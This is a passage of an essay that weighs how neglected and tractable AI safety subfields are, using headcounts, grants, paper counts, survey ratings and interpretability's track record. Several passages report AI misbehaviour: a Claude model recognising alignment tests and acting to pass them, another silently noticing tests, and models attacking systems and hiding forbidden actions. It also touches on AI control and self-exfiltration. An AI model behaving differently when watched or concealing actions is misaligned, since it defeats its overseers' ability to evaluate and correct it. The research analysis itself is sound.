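The effort behind each paper also varies. Dividing the papers by McAleese's headcounts gives 5.4 papers per FTE in interpretability and 0.55 in evaluations. Interpretability researchers are surely not ten times as productive. Many interpretability papers come from universities that the headcount omits, and a test of a company's unreleased model may take months without producing a conference paper.

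The interpretability figure also depends on where the boundary is drawn. The classifier had a separate class for reliability and "explainable AI", which tries to give users reasons for a model's outputs. Papers in that class don't count as safety papers, although some of their authors would say their work studies the inside of models.

### Counting grants

A 2026 dataset on the history of AI safety lists 79 grants worth $763.6 million in total. It assigns $326.1 million to field-building, $96.7 million to evaluations and $1.04 million to interpretability. In governance, Open Philanthropy made a single grant of $55 million over five years to found CSET in 2019.

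The interpretability figure of $1.04 million must be a small fraction of the subfield's total budget, because it comes to only about $8,500 for each of McAleese's 122 FTEs, for all years combined. Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay their interpretability researchers themselves. Goodfire, a start-up with 29 FTEs in McAleese's list, raised $50 million from investors, and the dataset separates such investments from grants because investors expect a return.

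Grants for general support cause a similar problem. When a funder pays the running costs of an organisation that does several kinds of research, nobody may record how much went to each. The dataset has $83.6 million in grants that can't be assigned to any safety subfield. Open Philanthropy's individual grants add up to $176.8 million, but its annual totals come to about $304.5 million. If even a few per cent of the difference went to interpretability, the subfield's total would be several times the recorded figure.

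Classification matters just as much for field-building and evaluations. The field-building total includes the £100 million (about $125 million) that the UK government gave to the taskforce behind its AI Security Institute. McAleese puts most of that institute's staff under evaluations. The dataset itself puts the Canadian and Australian institutes under evaluations, along with the European Union's AI Office, which McAleese puts under governance. Moving the UK taskforce's money to evaluations would make that the better-funded subfield, with about $222 million against $201 million for field-building.

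Some of these amounts are also multi-year budgets. The Canadian institute's $36.5 million covers five years and the Australian institute's $19.7 million covers four, so a donor who treated them as a single year's spending would overestimate how crowded the evaluations subfield is.

### Why the counts disagree

| Subfield | FTEs, 2025 | Conference papers, 2019–2026 | Individual grants, 2005 to mid-2026 |
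|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | 657 | $1.04 million |
| Evaluations | 100 | 55 (dangerous capabilities only) | $96.7 million |
| Governance | 223 | 26 | No published total; one grant of $55 million |
| Field-building | No category; 78 at four organisations | No category | $326.1 million |

Governance has the most people of the four subfields, but the fewest papers among those with a paper count. Interpretability has the most papers and, on the figures available, by far the least grant money. If interpretability and evaluations were equally important and equally tractable, the next unit of effort would do 1.2 times as much good in evaluations judging by headcount, and 12 times as much judging by papers. Judging by grants, it would do 93 times as much good in interpretability. The estimates based on papers and grants differ by a factor of more than 1,000, which is larger than most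 differences in importance or tractability that anyone would claim between two AI safety subfields.

The headcount is the best starting point for comparing the four subfields because it covers all of them, however roughly. The paper count is nearly useless for governance, and the grants are nearly useless for any subfield that companies pay for. Averaging the three measures would not help, because their errors have known causes and mostly known directions.

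The count also has to use the same units as the decision. Someone choosing a job needs the number of people already doing the work, while a donor needs the total funding from every source. If nobody has published that total, the donor can approximate it by multiplying the headcount by a cost per person. At an assumed $300,000 a year for each FTE, interpretability costs about $37 million and evaluations about $30 million. These figures are crude and leave out computing costs above the average, but they are far closer to the truth than $1.04 million.

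### Deciding whose work counts

All of these counts have to draw a line between people working on a problem and people whose work happens to help with it. The line is hardest to draw in universities. Around 2020, one advocate of counting academic work put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at roughly 84,000 to 103,000. With so many people, only a sliver of their work has to be relevant for their contribution to rival that of the dedicated safety organisations. The relevant share is

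(C × c × L) + (S × L)

Here C is the share of academic AI work that makes systems more capable, c is the fraction of that work that also makes present systems safer, and S is the share aimed directly at the safety of present systems. L is the fraction of work on present systems that will still help with much more advanced ones.

Suppose there are 90,000 academics and, using invented percentages, C is 80%, c is 5%, S is 5% and L is 10%. The relevant share is then 0.4% + 0.5% = 0.9%, or 810 people. The advocate discounted academic work by 80% because it isn't aimed at the problem, which would leave the equivalent of 162 dedicated researchers. If L is only 1%, that number falls to 16. The advocate concluded that academics probably contributed at least as much as the dedicated community, to within an order of magnitude, but had little confidence in any particular number.

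Several safety researchers disagreed. One expected alignment to need focused attention, so people with other goals would seldom help with its core problems. This researcher guessed that the dedicated community did about 70% of the work, weighted by value, which implies a discount much steeper than 80%. The disagreement is largely about L, which is higher if advanced AI comes from scaling up methods academics already study. An engineer agreed with the advocate that much safety work isn't neglected, but judged that over 90% of research on explainable AI had very little value for understanding how models work, because most of it aims to make users trust a model.

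Most of the conference papers judged to be about safety have no known link to a safety organisation, which gives the advocate some support. But the critics dispute how useful the work is, and a classifier given only titles and abstracts can't measure that.

Outside work probably helps some subfields more than others, which can change their ranking. If it doubled the effective effort in every subfield, their order would stay the same. Companies in many industries need models that don't break on unfamiliar inputs, and the same engineer, who installs AI systems in hospital radiology clinics, described building extra models just to detect unusual images. Such work adds to robustness research, but outside work rarely trains new AI safety researchers, so a count of dedicated staff probably comes closer to the full effort in field-building.

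80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, meaning the work of groups that consciously aim at the problem, and accounts for indirect effort in its tractability score. If the analyst adjusts tractability correctly, this gives the same marginal value as counting both kinds of effort. Let D be the direct effort and E the indirect effort, discounted for relevance. Total effort is D + E, so the next person adds about k ÷ (D + E) of a solution, where k is tractability as before. If the analyst counts only D, a 1% increase in D raises total effort by only D ÷ (D + E) of 1%, so tractability with respect to direct effort is k × D ÷ (D + E). Dividing by D gives k ÷ (D + E) again.

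Suppose a subfield has 100 direct workers and indirect work equivalent to 300 more, and k is 0.1. Both methods then give 0.025% as the share of the problem the next person would solve. Counting only the 100 direct workers and leaving k at 0.1 would give 0.1%, which is four times too high.

McAleese's headcount describes a single moment, while the papers and grants accumulate over years. If one subfield has had 100 people for ten years and another has had 100 people for one, the headcount makes them look equally neglected, but the older one has absorbed ten times as much work. The accumulated total suits research whose results last, such as a malaria vaccine, and current effort suits work that has to be repeated, such as distributing malaria nets or testing each new model before release.

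Old research can also lose its value when AI methods change. Adversarial robustness, which protects models against inputs designed to fool them, was the largest safety subdomain at the conferences from 2020 to 2022. If its findings from those years no longer apply, an analyst should discount them, like academic work that doesn't carry over. Failed research still counts as effort because it shows newcomers which ideas not to try again.

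Adjusting a subfield's headcount for quality changes how neglected it looks only if the next person to join is more or less productive than the people already there. Suppose the 100 people in a subfield are each half as productive as a typical safety researcher, so their effective number is 50. A newcomer who is also half as productive adds 0.5 ÷ 50, or 1%, the same as without the adjustment. A fully productive newcomer adds 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. So a donor who considers a crowded subfield neglected because most of its research is poor should have some reason to think that the next grant will pay for better research.

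### Comparing unrepresentative slices

Nobody can count all the effort ever put into a subfield, so analysts compare slices of it, such as one year's grants or one country's researchers. A slice gives a sound estimate of the ratio between two subfields' totals if it holds about the same share of each total, even if that share is small. If the shares differ by some factor, the estimated ratio will be wrong by that factor.

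Counting only grants can greatly distort comparisons between subfields. In the individual grants, field-building received about 314 times as much as interpretability ($326.1 million compared with $1.04 million). Adding the $50 million that investors put into one company, Goodfire, brings interpretability to about $51 million and lowers the ratio to 6.4. The ratio falls this far because philanthropists and governments provide much of the money for field-building but only a small part of the money for interpretability. Including what Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend on interpretability would lower it further.

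An analyst who has only a partial count can divide it by the estimated share of the subfield's work that it covers. For example, if machine-learning conferences publish 50% of the useful output in interpretability and 1% in governance, the 657 interpretability papers represent about 1,300 pieces of work and the 26 governance papers about 2,600, which makes governance the more crowded subfield. These percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to defend. But if percentages within a plausible range can reverse the order, the original counts are not good evidence of which subfield is more crowded.

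The part of a field that an analyst knows best is often the least representative. Someone who works among safety nonprofits will notice new nonprofits but may miss Chinese laboratories, which one reader noted were absent from McAleese's list. Comparing counts for two kinds of interpretability research is safer than comparing counts for interpretability and governance, because related subfields tend to have similar funders, countries and publishing habits.

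### Why a subfield might be empty

Even a correct count doesn't show why a subfield has so few people. Others may have overlooked it, or they may have examined it and decided it wasn't worth their time.

Economists would expect the second explanation to be common wherever funders are well informed and want the same things. If all other donors share your values, know what you know and give each dollar where it will do the most good, they will move money into any subfield that offers more good per dollar than the others until that advantage disappears. Every funded subfield then ends up with the same marginal value, whether it has 50 people or 500. A subfield would go unfunded only if even the first dollar would do less good there than elsewhere, so choosing the emptiest subfield would mean choosing one of the worst.

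Real funders aren't fully rational or united, so neglectedness is still somewhat useful as a guide. It becomes less useful the more closely other funders share your values and the more they know that you don't. Estimating importance and tractability separately doesn't fully solve this, because other funders may have stayed away for reasons your estimates miss.

Suppose again that two subfields look equally important and equally tractable, but one has 50 people and the other has 500, so the smaller one seems to have a tenfold advantage. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that the difference in staffing is an accident, and a 50% chance that others have correctly judged the smaller subfield to be a tenth as promising, in which case the marginal values are equal. The expected advantage is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1, or 5.5 times, instead of ten. In the 80,000 Hours equation, this correction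 belongs in importance or tractability, because neglectedness is the same whatever the reason for it. An analyst who gives every subfield about the same tractability is assuming that a subfield's size is no evidence of its promise.

The correction should usually be larger within AI safety than between causes. Governments that spend heavily on health and little on farmed animals don't share an animal charity's values, so their neglect of animals is weak evidence of how much good a donation would do. But many AI safety funders read the same research and worry about the same catastrophes. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 of the conference safety papers, while the next philanthropic funder appears in 10. When one funder is that dominant, a subfield may be empty because the funder's staff considered and rejected it, or equally because the few people there didn't have time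 to investigate it, and asking them which is true takes little time.

Defenders of neglectedness reply that people who use the criterion well already ask why an area is neglected, and that it has a good record where results are known. They also argue that the effective altruism movement, which supplied much of AI safety's early money, is still small and unusual, so others have not already taken its best opportunities. This argument supports AI safety as a whole better than it supports a neglected subfield, where the other funders often belong to the same movement.

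Both sides agree that the best subfields to look for are those that others neglect for reasons unrelated to how much good the work would do. One predictable reason is a difference in values. Companies have a commercial motive to stop their models from embarrassing them, investors want research that leads to a product, and governments increasingly pay for AI safety in the name of national security. Work that nobody can sell, and that would mainly benefit people in other countries or future generations, is likely to get less from all of them than its importance justifies. Finding few people and little money in such work is therefore weaker evidence against it.

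A subfield's history can also help show how neglected it is. In McAleese's list, 8 active FTEs work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised decision-makers, and 11 work on AI control, the study of how to get useful work from models that may be trying to subvert their developers. The two look about equally neglected, but agent foundations is among the oldest parts of AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which pioneered it, moved from technical research to communications and policy in 2024, after many donors had turned to funding experiments on language models. A newcomer would benefit from finding out what the people who left had learned.

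AI control became a formal research agenda only around 2023, so the small number of people working on it is weaker evidence that others have tried it and given up than it would be in an older field. McAleese also undercounts them by listing the staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute under other headings, although Arb Research includes all four among the organizations working on control.

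## Judging how tractable a subfield is

A more careful count gives a better estimate of neglectedness, but tractability depends on the "share of the problem solved", which nobody can observe. Malaria researchers can at least count deaths, while AI safety researchers are mostly trying to prevent disasters that have not happened, and they disagree about what a finished solution would look like.

The measures they do have can mislead. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, which made the problem look solved. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and took the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a "steering vector", a pattern of internal activity linked to recognising a test, and the rate rose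 to roughly 8%.

In some subfields, researchers don't even agree on what to measure. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes two rival measures of progress in interpretability, one for understanding a model and one for changing what it does, and argues that the second crowds out the first. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* devotes a section to the different axes of progress, and a project can advance on one axis without advancing on another.

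Without a direct measurement, analysts can ask experts, compare past progress with a subfield's goals, or start from a default figure.

### Asking experts

The most detailed expert ratings come from a survey that O'Brien and colleagues published with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents picked the categories they knew from a list of 20. For each sub-area within those categories, they rated their agreement with one statement about importance and one about tractability, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The tractability statement said that about $10 million of additional, targeted investment over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average importance and tractability ratings to get a score they call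 "promise", which has a maximum of 25.

The table shows the five sub-areas with the highest promise and five that respondents considered important but hard. The number of ratings is in brackets.

| Sub-area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons knowledge | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
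| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 14.63 |
| Supply-chain integrity | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 13.71 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
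| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 (4) | 3.00 (4) | 12.00 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 11.00 |

Respondents preferred practical testing and monitoring to theory. They gave the lowest scores to work on the mathematics of deep learning, such as how training algorithms search for good solutions. O'Brien and colleagues list the nine sub-areas where importance exceeds tractability by the most. Six of the nine concern security, and two are ideas for supervising very capable systems.

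A low tractability score on this scale may only mean that $10 million is too little. Securing a supply chain takes changes to hardware, software and the companies that make them, so a small grant might achieve almost nothing while a government programme could achieve a lot. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger initiatives over two to five years for this kind of work. A funder with $200 million should therefore not rule out access control because of its score of 2.75.

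Interpretability is rated roughly average for tractability. Its seven sub-areas have a mean score of 3.46, compared with 3.53 for all 76 sub-areas that received enough ratings.

| Interpretability sub-area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) |
| Transparency | 4.13 (8) | 3.63 (8) |
| Explainability | 4.00 (7) | 3.43 (7) |
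| Interpretability foundations | 3.38 (8) | 3.43 (7) |
| Developmental interpretability | 3.75 (8) | 3.29 (7) |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows) | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) |

A related sub-area, the mechanistic understanding of how language models reason, scored 5.00 for importance and 3.50 for tractability. These scores put it on both the list of the 15 most promising sub-areas and the list of important but hard ones.

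### How far to trust the ratings

Eight of the top 15 sub-areas have only three or four tractability ratings. Forecasting, which four people rated, would have dropped from first place to fifth if one of them had answered two points lower. Some other scores are much firmer. Sixteen people rated detecting hidden abilities in models, and the published mean (4.25) and variance (0.20) are only possible if all 16 agreed or strongly agreed with the tractability statement. Feature and circuit analysis averaged 3.17, but its six respondents were divided. The same arithmetic shows that at least one strongly agreed and at least one disagreed.

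Respondents may also have favoured their own work. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers whose papers exemplified each sub-area, and asked respondents to rate only the sub-areas they knew. The people who know a sub-area best are often those who would receive the $10 million. Because the survey was anonymous, they could not check for this bias. It would do little harm if everyone exaggerated equally, but a category's scores depend on who chose to rate it. All the sub-areas on interactions between AI agents finished in the top 30, but no more than seven people rated each one. Comparisons within a category are safer, because largely the same people rated every sub-area in it. The gap between validating interpretability methods and analysing circuits is therefore better evidence than the gap between interpretability and evaluations.

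The survey left out governance and field-building, and it gives no score for 29 technical sub-areas because too few people rated them. These 29 include everything under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research. The lack of a score isn't evidence for or against an area's tractability.

The ratings also measure agreement with a statement, not an amount of progress. Average tractability ratings range from 2.33 to 4.33, but a respondent who rates one area 4 and another 2 doesn't mean that the money would achieve twice as much in the first. If promise scores were real quantities, the best of the 76 sub-areas would be only 4.6 times as good as the worst. An analyst can use the scores to rank sub-areas, but needs other evidence to say how much they differ.

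### Why the survey score already includes crowding

The tractability statement is about what an *additional* $10 million would do, so the answer depends on how much money the subfield already has. This makes it closer to the Founders Pledge definition (progress per extra dollar) than to the 80,000 Hours definition (progress per doubling).

Suppose $10 million of work has gone into one sub-area and $100 million into another, and k, the measure of tractability in the logarithmic formula, is 0.1 for both. Another $10 million would solve 0.1 × ln(2), or 6.9%, of the first problem and 0.1 × ln(1.1), or about 0.95%, of the second. An accurate respondent would rate the first sub-area as more promising purely because it is less crowded. Promise ratings already roughly rank sub-areas by marginal value, so multiplying them by neglectedness would wrongly increase the first sub-area's advantage from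 about sevenfold to about 73-fold.

An analyst can calculate k by dividing the progress expected from $10 million by ln(1 + 10/R), where R is existing spending in millions of dollars. If respondents expected the same progress in both sub-areas, k would be about seven times as high in the crowded one.

The effect could be large. At $300,000 a year per person, $10 million over two years pays for about 17 people. They would add 14% to McAleese's count of 122 people in interpretability, but would more than double the 11 he lists under AI control. He undercounts control, so the true difference is smaller. Control mechanisms for untrusted models scored 4.25 for tractability, well above the interpretability average, and part of that lead may be because the same money expands a tiny subfield by a larger proportion.

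Some respondents may have ignored the word "additional" and answered a simpler question, such as whether researchers know how to make progress. In that case, their answers about promise don't account for crowding, and multiplying by neglectedness would be right. The published answers don't show which question people had in mind, so an analyst who includes neglectedness should check whether the ranking changes without it.

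### Comparing progress with a subfield's own goals

Past progress offers an estimate that doesn't depend on anyone's rating scale. If a subfield had solved a share S₁ of its problem when total effort was R₁, and has solved S₂ now that total effort is R₂, then

share solved per doubling = (S₂ − S₁) ÷ log₂(R₂/R₁)

The denominator is the number of times effort has doubled. Estimating the numerator still takes judgement, but about the past, so other people can dispute it with evidence. The goal should come from a document written before the results, because researchers tend to restate their aims to match what they achieved.

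Interpretability has such a document. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues on transformers, the type of network behind language models. Elhage and colleagues hoped to reverse-engineer a model's computations, much as a programmer turns compiled software back into readable source code. Doing so might let researchers explain current safety problems, identify new ones, and perhaps anticipate problems in models not yet built.

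Attempts to reverse-engineer models completely have a poor record. Researchers first looked for neurons that each stood for one concept, but most neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In 2023 they had more success with sparse autoencoders, smaller networks that re-express a model's activity as a long list of "features", each ideally standing for one concept. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how tens of millions of dollars in investment followed, and how hopes for the method faded in 2024 and 2025. Teams that mapped the same model got different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no religious connection.

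Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and concluded in December 2025 that it had made significant tactical errors. Its researchers had improved how accurately the features reproduced a model's activity without knowing how accurate they needed to be for the method to be useful. They learned more from practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier made from a few interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false, and the method did similarly poorly at removing knowledge from a model. It did help researchers discover things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model plans ahead.

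The team dropped complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers now choose a safety problem, find a task on today's models that stands in for it, and try the simplest method first. Near-complete reverse-engineering seemed far out of reach to them, though they did not call it impossible. One reason was that the features always leave some of a model's activity unexplained, and another was that a model often compensates when researchers disable one of its components. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind went further in an 80,000 Hours interview, which Robert Wiblin introduced by warning that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. By the following summer, Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) described interpretability research that included auditing models for misalignment and improving control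 and monitoring.

The record on explaining and finding safety problems in existing models is better. The Sonnet 4.5 case counts as a success because researchers used a model's internal activity to repair a test that had stopped working. The repair needed little of the older programme, since the best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and sparse autoencoders did not beat it. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports two further advances from 2026. Natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activity into readable descriptions, revealed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. The Jacobian lens picks out concepts that a model is using in the middle of its reasoning. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described in *Circuits Updates* a version of the lens that finds those concepts more reliably,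 though they presented the result as preliminary.

The credit these interpretability methods deserve depends on what simpler methods could have done. Early attempts to detect lies with sparse autoencoders generally did no better than simpler techniques. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the part of a natural language autoencoder that writes the descriptions can invent thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace a given description to the part of the model's activity that led to it. An analyst should count only what interpretability adds beyond reading a model's output, and should discount findings that nobody can verify.

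Work on anticipating problems in future models has almost no track record, because those models don't exist yet. Google DeepMind acknowledges that researchers can rarely study such problems directly and have to rely on present-day stand-ins.

### What a change of direction shows

A subfield's researchers know its difficulties better than outsiders do, so their decision to abandon a goal is evidence about tractability, though its strength depends on their reasons. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks, towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons given are mainly about the need for this research rather than the difficulty of the old aim, which makes the decision weaker evidence about tractability. Newer models do more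 of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why.

A team can leave a tractable problem because another has become more urgent. Lindsey's update is therefore weaker evidence that full understanding is intractable than that applied interpretability has become more important. Google DeepMind's account is better evidence about tractability because it reports failed predictions and disappointment. But Google DeepMind also gave new opportunities as a reason for its shift, since newer models show more of the behaviour that safety researchers want to study.

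In October 2026, however, Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire called it "highly speculative" but possible that interpretability was far more tractable than people had assumed. He argued that researchers, himself included, had misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. For example, a neuron in an image model that seemed to detect both cats and cars was detecting a V shape. *I Can See Everything* reports preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights, which suggested that roughly 90% of the units examined had one main function and about 7% had two related functions. Cammarata found similar results in far larger models.

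Some OpenAI employees saw this as a historic moment, while several interpretability researchers considered it merely good work. *I Can See Everything* takes a position between the two, and points out that the 90% figure can't be compared directly with an earlier figure of 1.7%. *The Beauty of Something Grown* takes the possibility of a breakthrough seriously but describes the field as "very far from being solved". The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been discussing an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, which gives the company a commercial reason to present its problem as solvable.

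Naming what neurons do is also only part of the 2021 goal. testingthewaters finds the evidence careful, and notes that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised one measure of error by only 2.9%. But the original motivation included behaviour in situations unlike anything in a model's training data, and a label that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not describe what it does in those situations. A complete explanation must also show how the neurons work together.

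An analyst can turn this record into rough numbers. Wiblin describes growth from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Suppose the headcount rose from 10 to 320, which is five doublings, and that the field has achieved 5% of a complete understanding of models and 30% of a narrower goal, useful audits of current models. These invented percentages imply 1% per doubling for the first goal and 6% for the second. If full understanding is worth 100 units and useful audits are worth 20, another doubling is worth 1 unit when aimed at full understanding and 1.2 when aimed at audits. Switching to audits makes interpretability look six times as tractable but only slightly more valuable to work on, because audits are worth less. Multiplying the importance of full understanding by the tractability of audits would give 6 units, which no actual project would deliver.

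Suppose there is a 20% chance that Cammarata is right and that a doubling would achieve 10% of full understanding instead of 1%. The expected progress is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%, which is worth 2.8 units. Full understanding then ranks higher again, even though the analyst thinks the pessimists are probably right.

This example shows a general weakness of track records. Progress in basic research can come in rare, large steps, and the years before such a step look like failure. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. Google DeepMind answers that long-term progress usually breaks into shorter steps, and that research with regular feedback moves faster. Track records are more informative for work that follows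 this pattern, such as building better monitors, than for work that depends on a single discovery.

The formula can also overstate tractability by including progress that didn't come from adding researchers. Better models gave interpretability researchers more to study, and AI agents now carry out some of their investigations. If half of the progress came from these changes, the share of the problem solved by doubling the number of researchers is half of what the formula gives.

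### Starting from a default range

For a new subfield with no record and no survey scores, an analyst can start from how tractable problems usually are. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability varies much less than importance or neglectedness. The 80,000 Hours scales span eight powers of ten for importance, six for neglectedness and four for tractability, but the essay argues that two or three powers of ten is a more realistic range for the tractability of problems people consider.

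The argument assumes logarithmic returns and a baseline problem with a 10% chance of being solved each time effort doubles. A problem ten times less tractable has a 1% chance per doubling, so it needs ten doublings, or 1,024 (2¹⁰) times the effort, to reach the 10% that the baseline problem reaches with one.

| Tractability | Progress per doubling | Extra effort needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
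| Ten times below baseline | 1% | Ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort |
| Baseline | 10% | One doubling |
| Ten times above baseline | 100% | About 7% more effort |

According to the essay, a thousandfold increase in effort would give most problems that are solvable in principle at least a 10% chance of being solved. This includes even starting a Mars colony and solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Such problems are no more than ten times less tractable than the baseline. One doubling of effort would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but people rarely find an important, neglected problem that easy. Most problems therefore lie between a tenth of the baseline and ten times it, a 100-fold range.

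The same test works for a single subfield. Doubling McAleese's figure of 122 interpretability researchers ten times gives about 125,000. Someone who thinks that many people would achieve at least a tenth of a full understanding of AI models should put interpretability's tractability at 1% per doubling or higher. A lower estimate needs an explanation of what would stop that many researchers from getting that far.

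The range helps guard against careless claims about tractability. If one problem is 300 times as important as another and equally neglected, a critic can't dismiss the difference just by saying that the more important problem is probably 100 times less tractable. That claim would put the two problems at opposite ends of the range, and the critic needs a specific reason to believe it.

### Where the default range fails

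Some problems may have no solution. The essay's example is teleportation, which the laws of physics might forbid. The chance that a problem is impossible reduces its expected tractability in proportion. If a subfield would otherwise make 10% progress per doubling, an even chance that its goal can't be reached lowers the expected progress to 5%. Impossibility alone puts a baseline problem outside the range only if the analyst is more than 90% sure of it. Few people are that sure about any major AI safety subfield, though some may be about particular goals, such as a mathematical proof that a very capable system will never cause harm.

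Other problems are solvable in principle, but nobody has a plan of attack. The mathematician Richard Hamming said this was why he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, despite the fame that success would have brought. More people can't help much if they don't know where to begin. According to a comment on the essay, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute saw no promising angle of attack on the core problem of AI risk. If the institute is right, technical alignment may fall well below the range, but work to slow or regulate AI development would not be affected.

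The logarithmic assumption can also fail for the next doubling in particular. One commenter calls it a starting point for people who know nothing about a problem's structure. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, it was clear that raising vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million would not produce and distribute a vaccine, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might help substantially. Another commenter investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and found no organisations to fund. In a field that is nearly empty, money may achieve little until someone builds a team that can use it.

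Past failure is weaker evidence against a subfield's tractability than it first appears. Failed work already lowers what the next person is expected to achieve, because it counts towards total effort, R. An analyst should lower k as well only if progress per doubling of effort has been worse than expected, since otherwise the same failures count against the subfield twice.

Tractability in AI safety also depends on time, because a safety method has to be ready before the systems that need it, whereas a mathematical proof is just as valuable if it takes 50 years. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers want their work to pay off within about ten years and give special weight to the next two to five. A problem that needs 20 years of experiments, each depending on the last, may be very tractable in principle but almost intractable in the time available, because hiring more people would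 not speed up the experiments in proportion.

The range applies only to problems of comparable breadth, as the cause-stuffing pump showed. If a researcher will solve alignment after 20 years of work, "solve alignment" and "solve the part that will be finished tomorrow" describe the same work today, so that work has the same marginal value under either description. But solving alignment is vastly more important than solving tomorrow's part, so it must be vastly less tractable.

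Even where the default's assumptions hold, its 100-fold range is wide compared with the differences between AI safety subfields. McAleese lists 223 people in governance and 8 in agent foundations, a 28-fold gap in neglectedness. If the two were equally important and equally tractable, agent foundations would score 28 times higher. But governance would score higher if tractability were 1% per doubling for agent foundations and 30% for governance, which are both within the default range. An analyst who has only the default should give both subfields 10% and treat each figure as uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction.

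## Checking whether extra effort brings diminishing returns

Agent foundations' 28-fold advantage over governance comes entirely from the 1/R term, which gives the value of the next person only if returns are logarithmic. The advantage shrinks if returns diminish more slowly, and can reverse if they increase. 80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* argues that the 100th person on a problem is likely to make a much larger difference than the 10,000th. Few people would dispute that, but there is much less evidence about fields with between about ten and a few hundred people, which is the size of most AI safety subfields.

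### Why returns usually diminish

Extra effort brings diminishing returns mainly because people solve the easy problems first. Cotton-Barratt imagines a field whose problems vary in difficulty over several powers of ten, with a similar number at each level, and where hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones. Suppose ten problems take one person-year each, ten take 10 and ten take 100. Researchers who start with the easiest finish the first ten in 10 person-years, but need 100 for the next ten and 1,000 for the last ten. Each batch brings roughly the same benefit but takes ten times the effort of the one before, so total benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of total effort.

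Researchers seldom know which problems are easy, but returns still diminish roughly logarithmically when they don't. Cotton-Barratt also modelled a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with people working on all of them at once. As total effort rose from 200 units to 1,000, the value of another unit fell to about a quarter of what it had been, close to the fifth that a logarithm predicts. From 1,000 to 2,000 units, it fell by a factor of only 1.4, rather than the predicted 2, because everyone was now working on the few problems left. The argument doesn't cover fields where one discovery is worth far more than any other.

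People working at the same time also duplicate each other's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) conservatively estimates that 100 times as much research effort in one year speeds up progress only about 30-fold. If a year's progress is proportional to effort raised to some power, that power is about 0.74, so doubling the workforce increases the year's progress by about 67%.

These arguments show that returns diminish, but not how fast. In a more general formula, the value of adding one more person is proportional to 1/R^η, where η (eta) measures how quickly returns diminish. η is 1 for logarithmic returns and 0 for linear returns, where every person achieves the same amount.

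| Pattern of returns | η | Value of the next person in a field of 10, relative to a field of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 1 times |
| Open Philanthropy's 2021 model of giving through GiveWell | 0.375 | 2.4 times |
| Square root | 0.5 | 3.2 times |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 10 times |

Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's finding that the number of first-rate contributors to a field grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, and with its square root in new ones. The number of first-rate contributors may be a poor measure of progress, however. AI safety is young, and if its subfields follow the square root, agent foundations' advantage over governance falls from 28-fold to about fivefold. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017) also warns that returns diminish less steeply than people often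 think.

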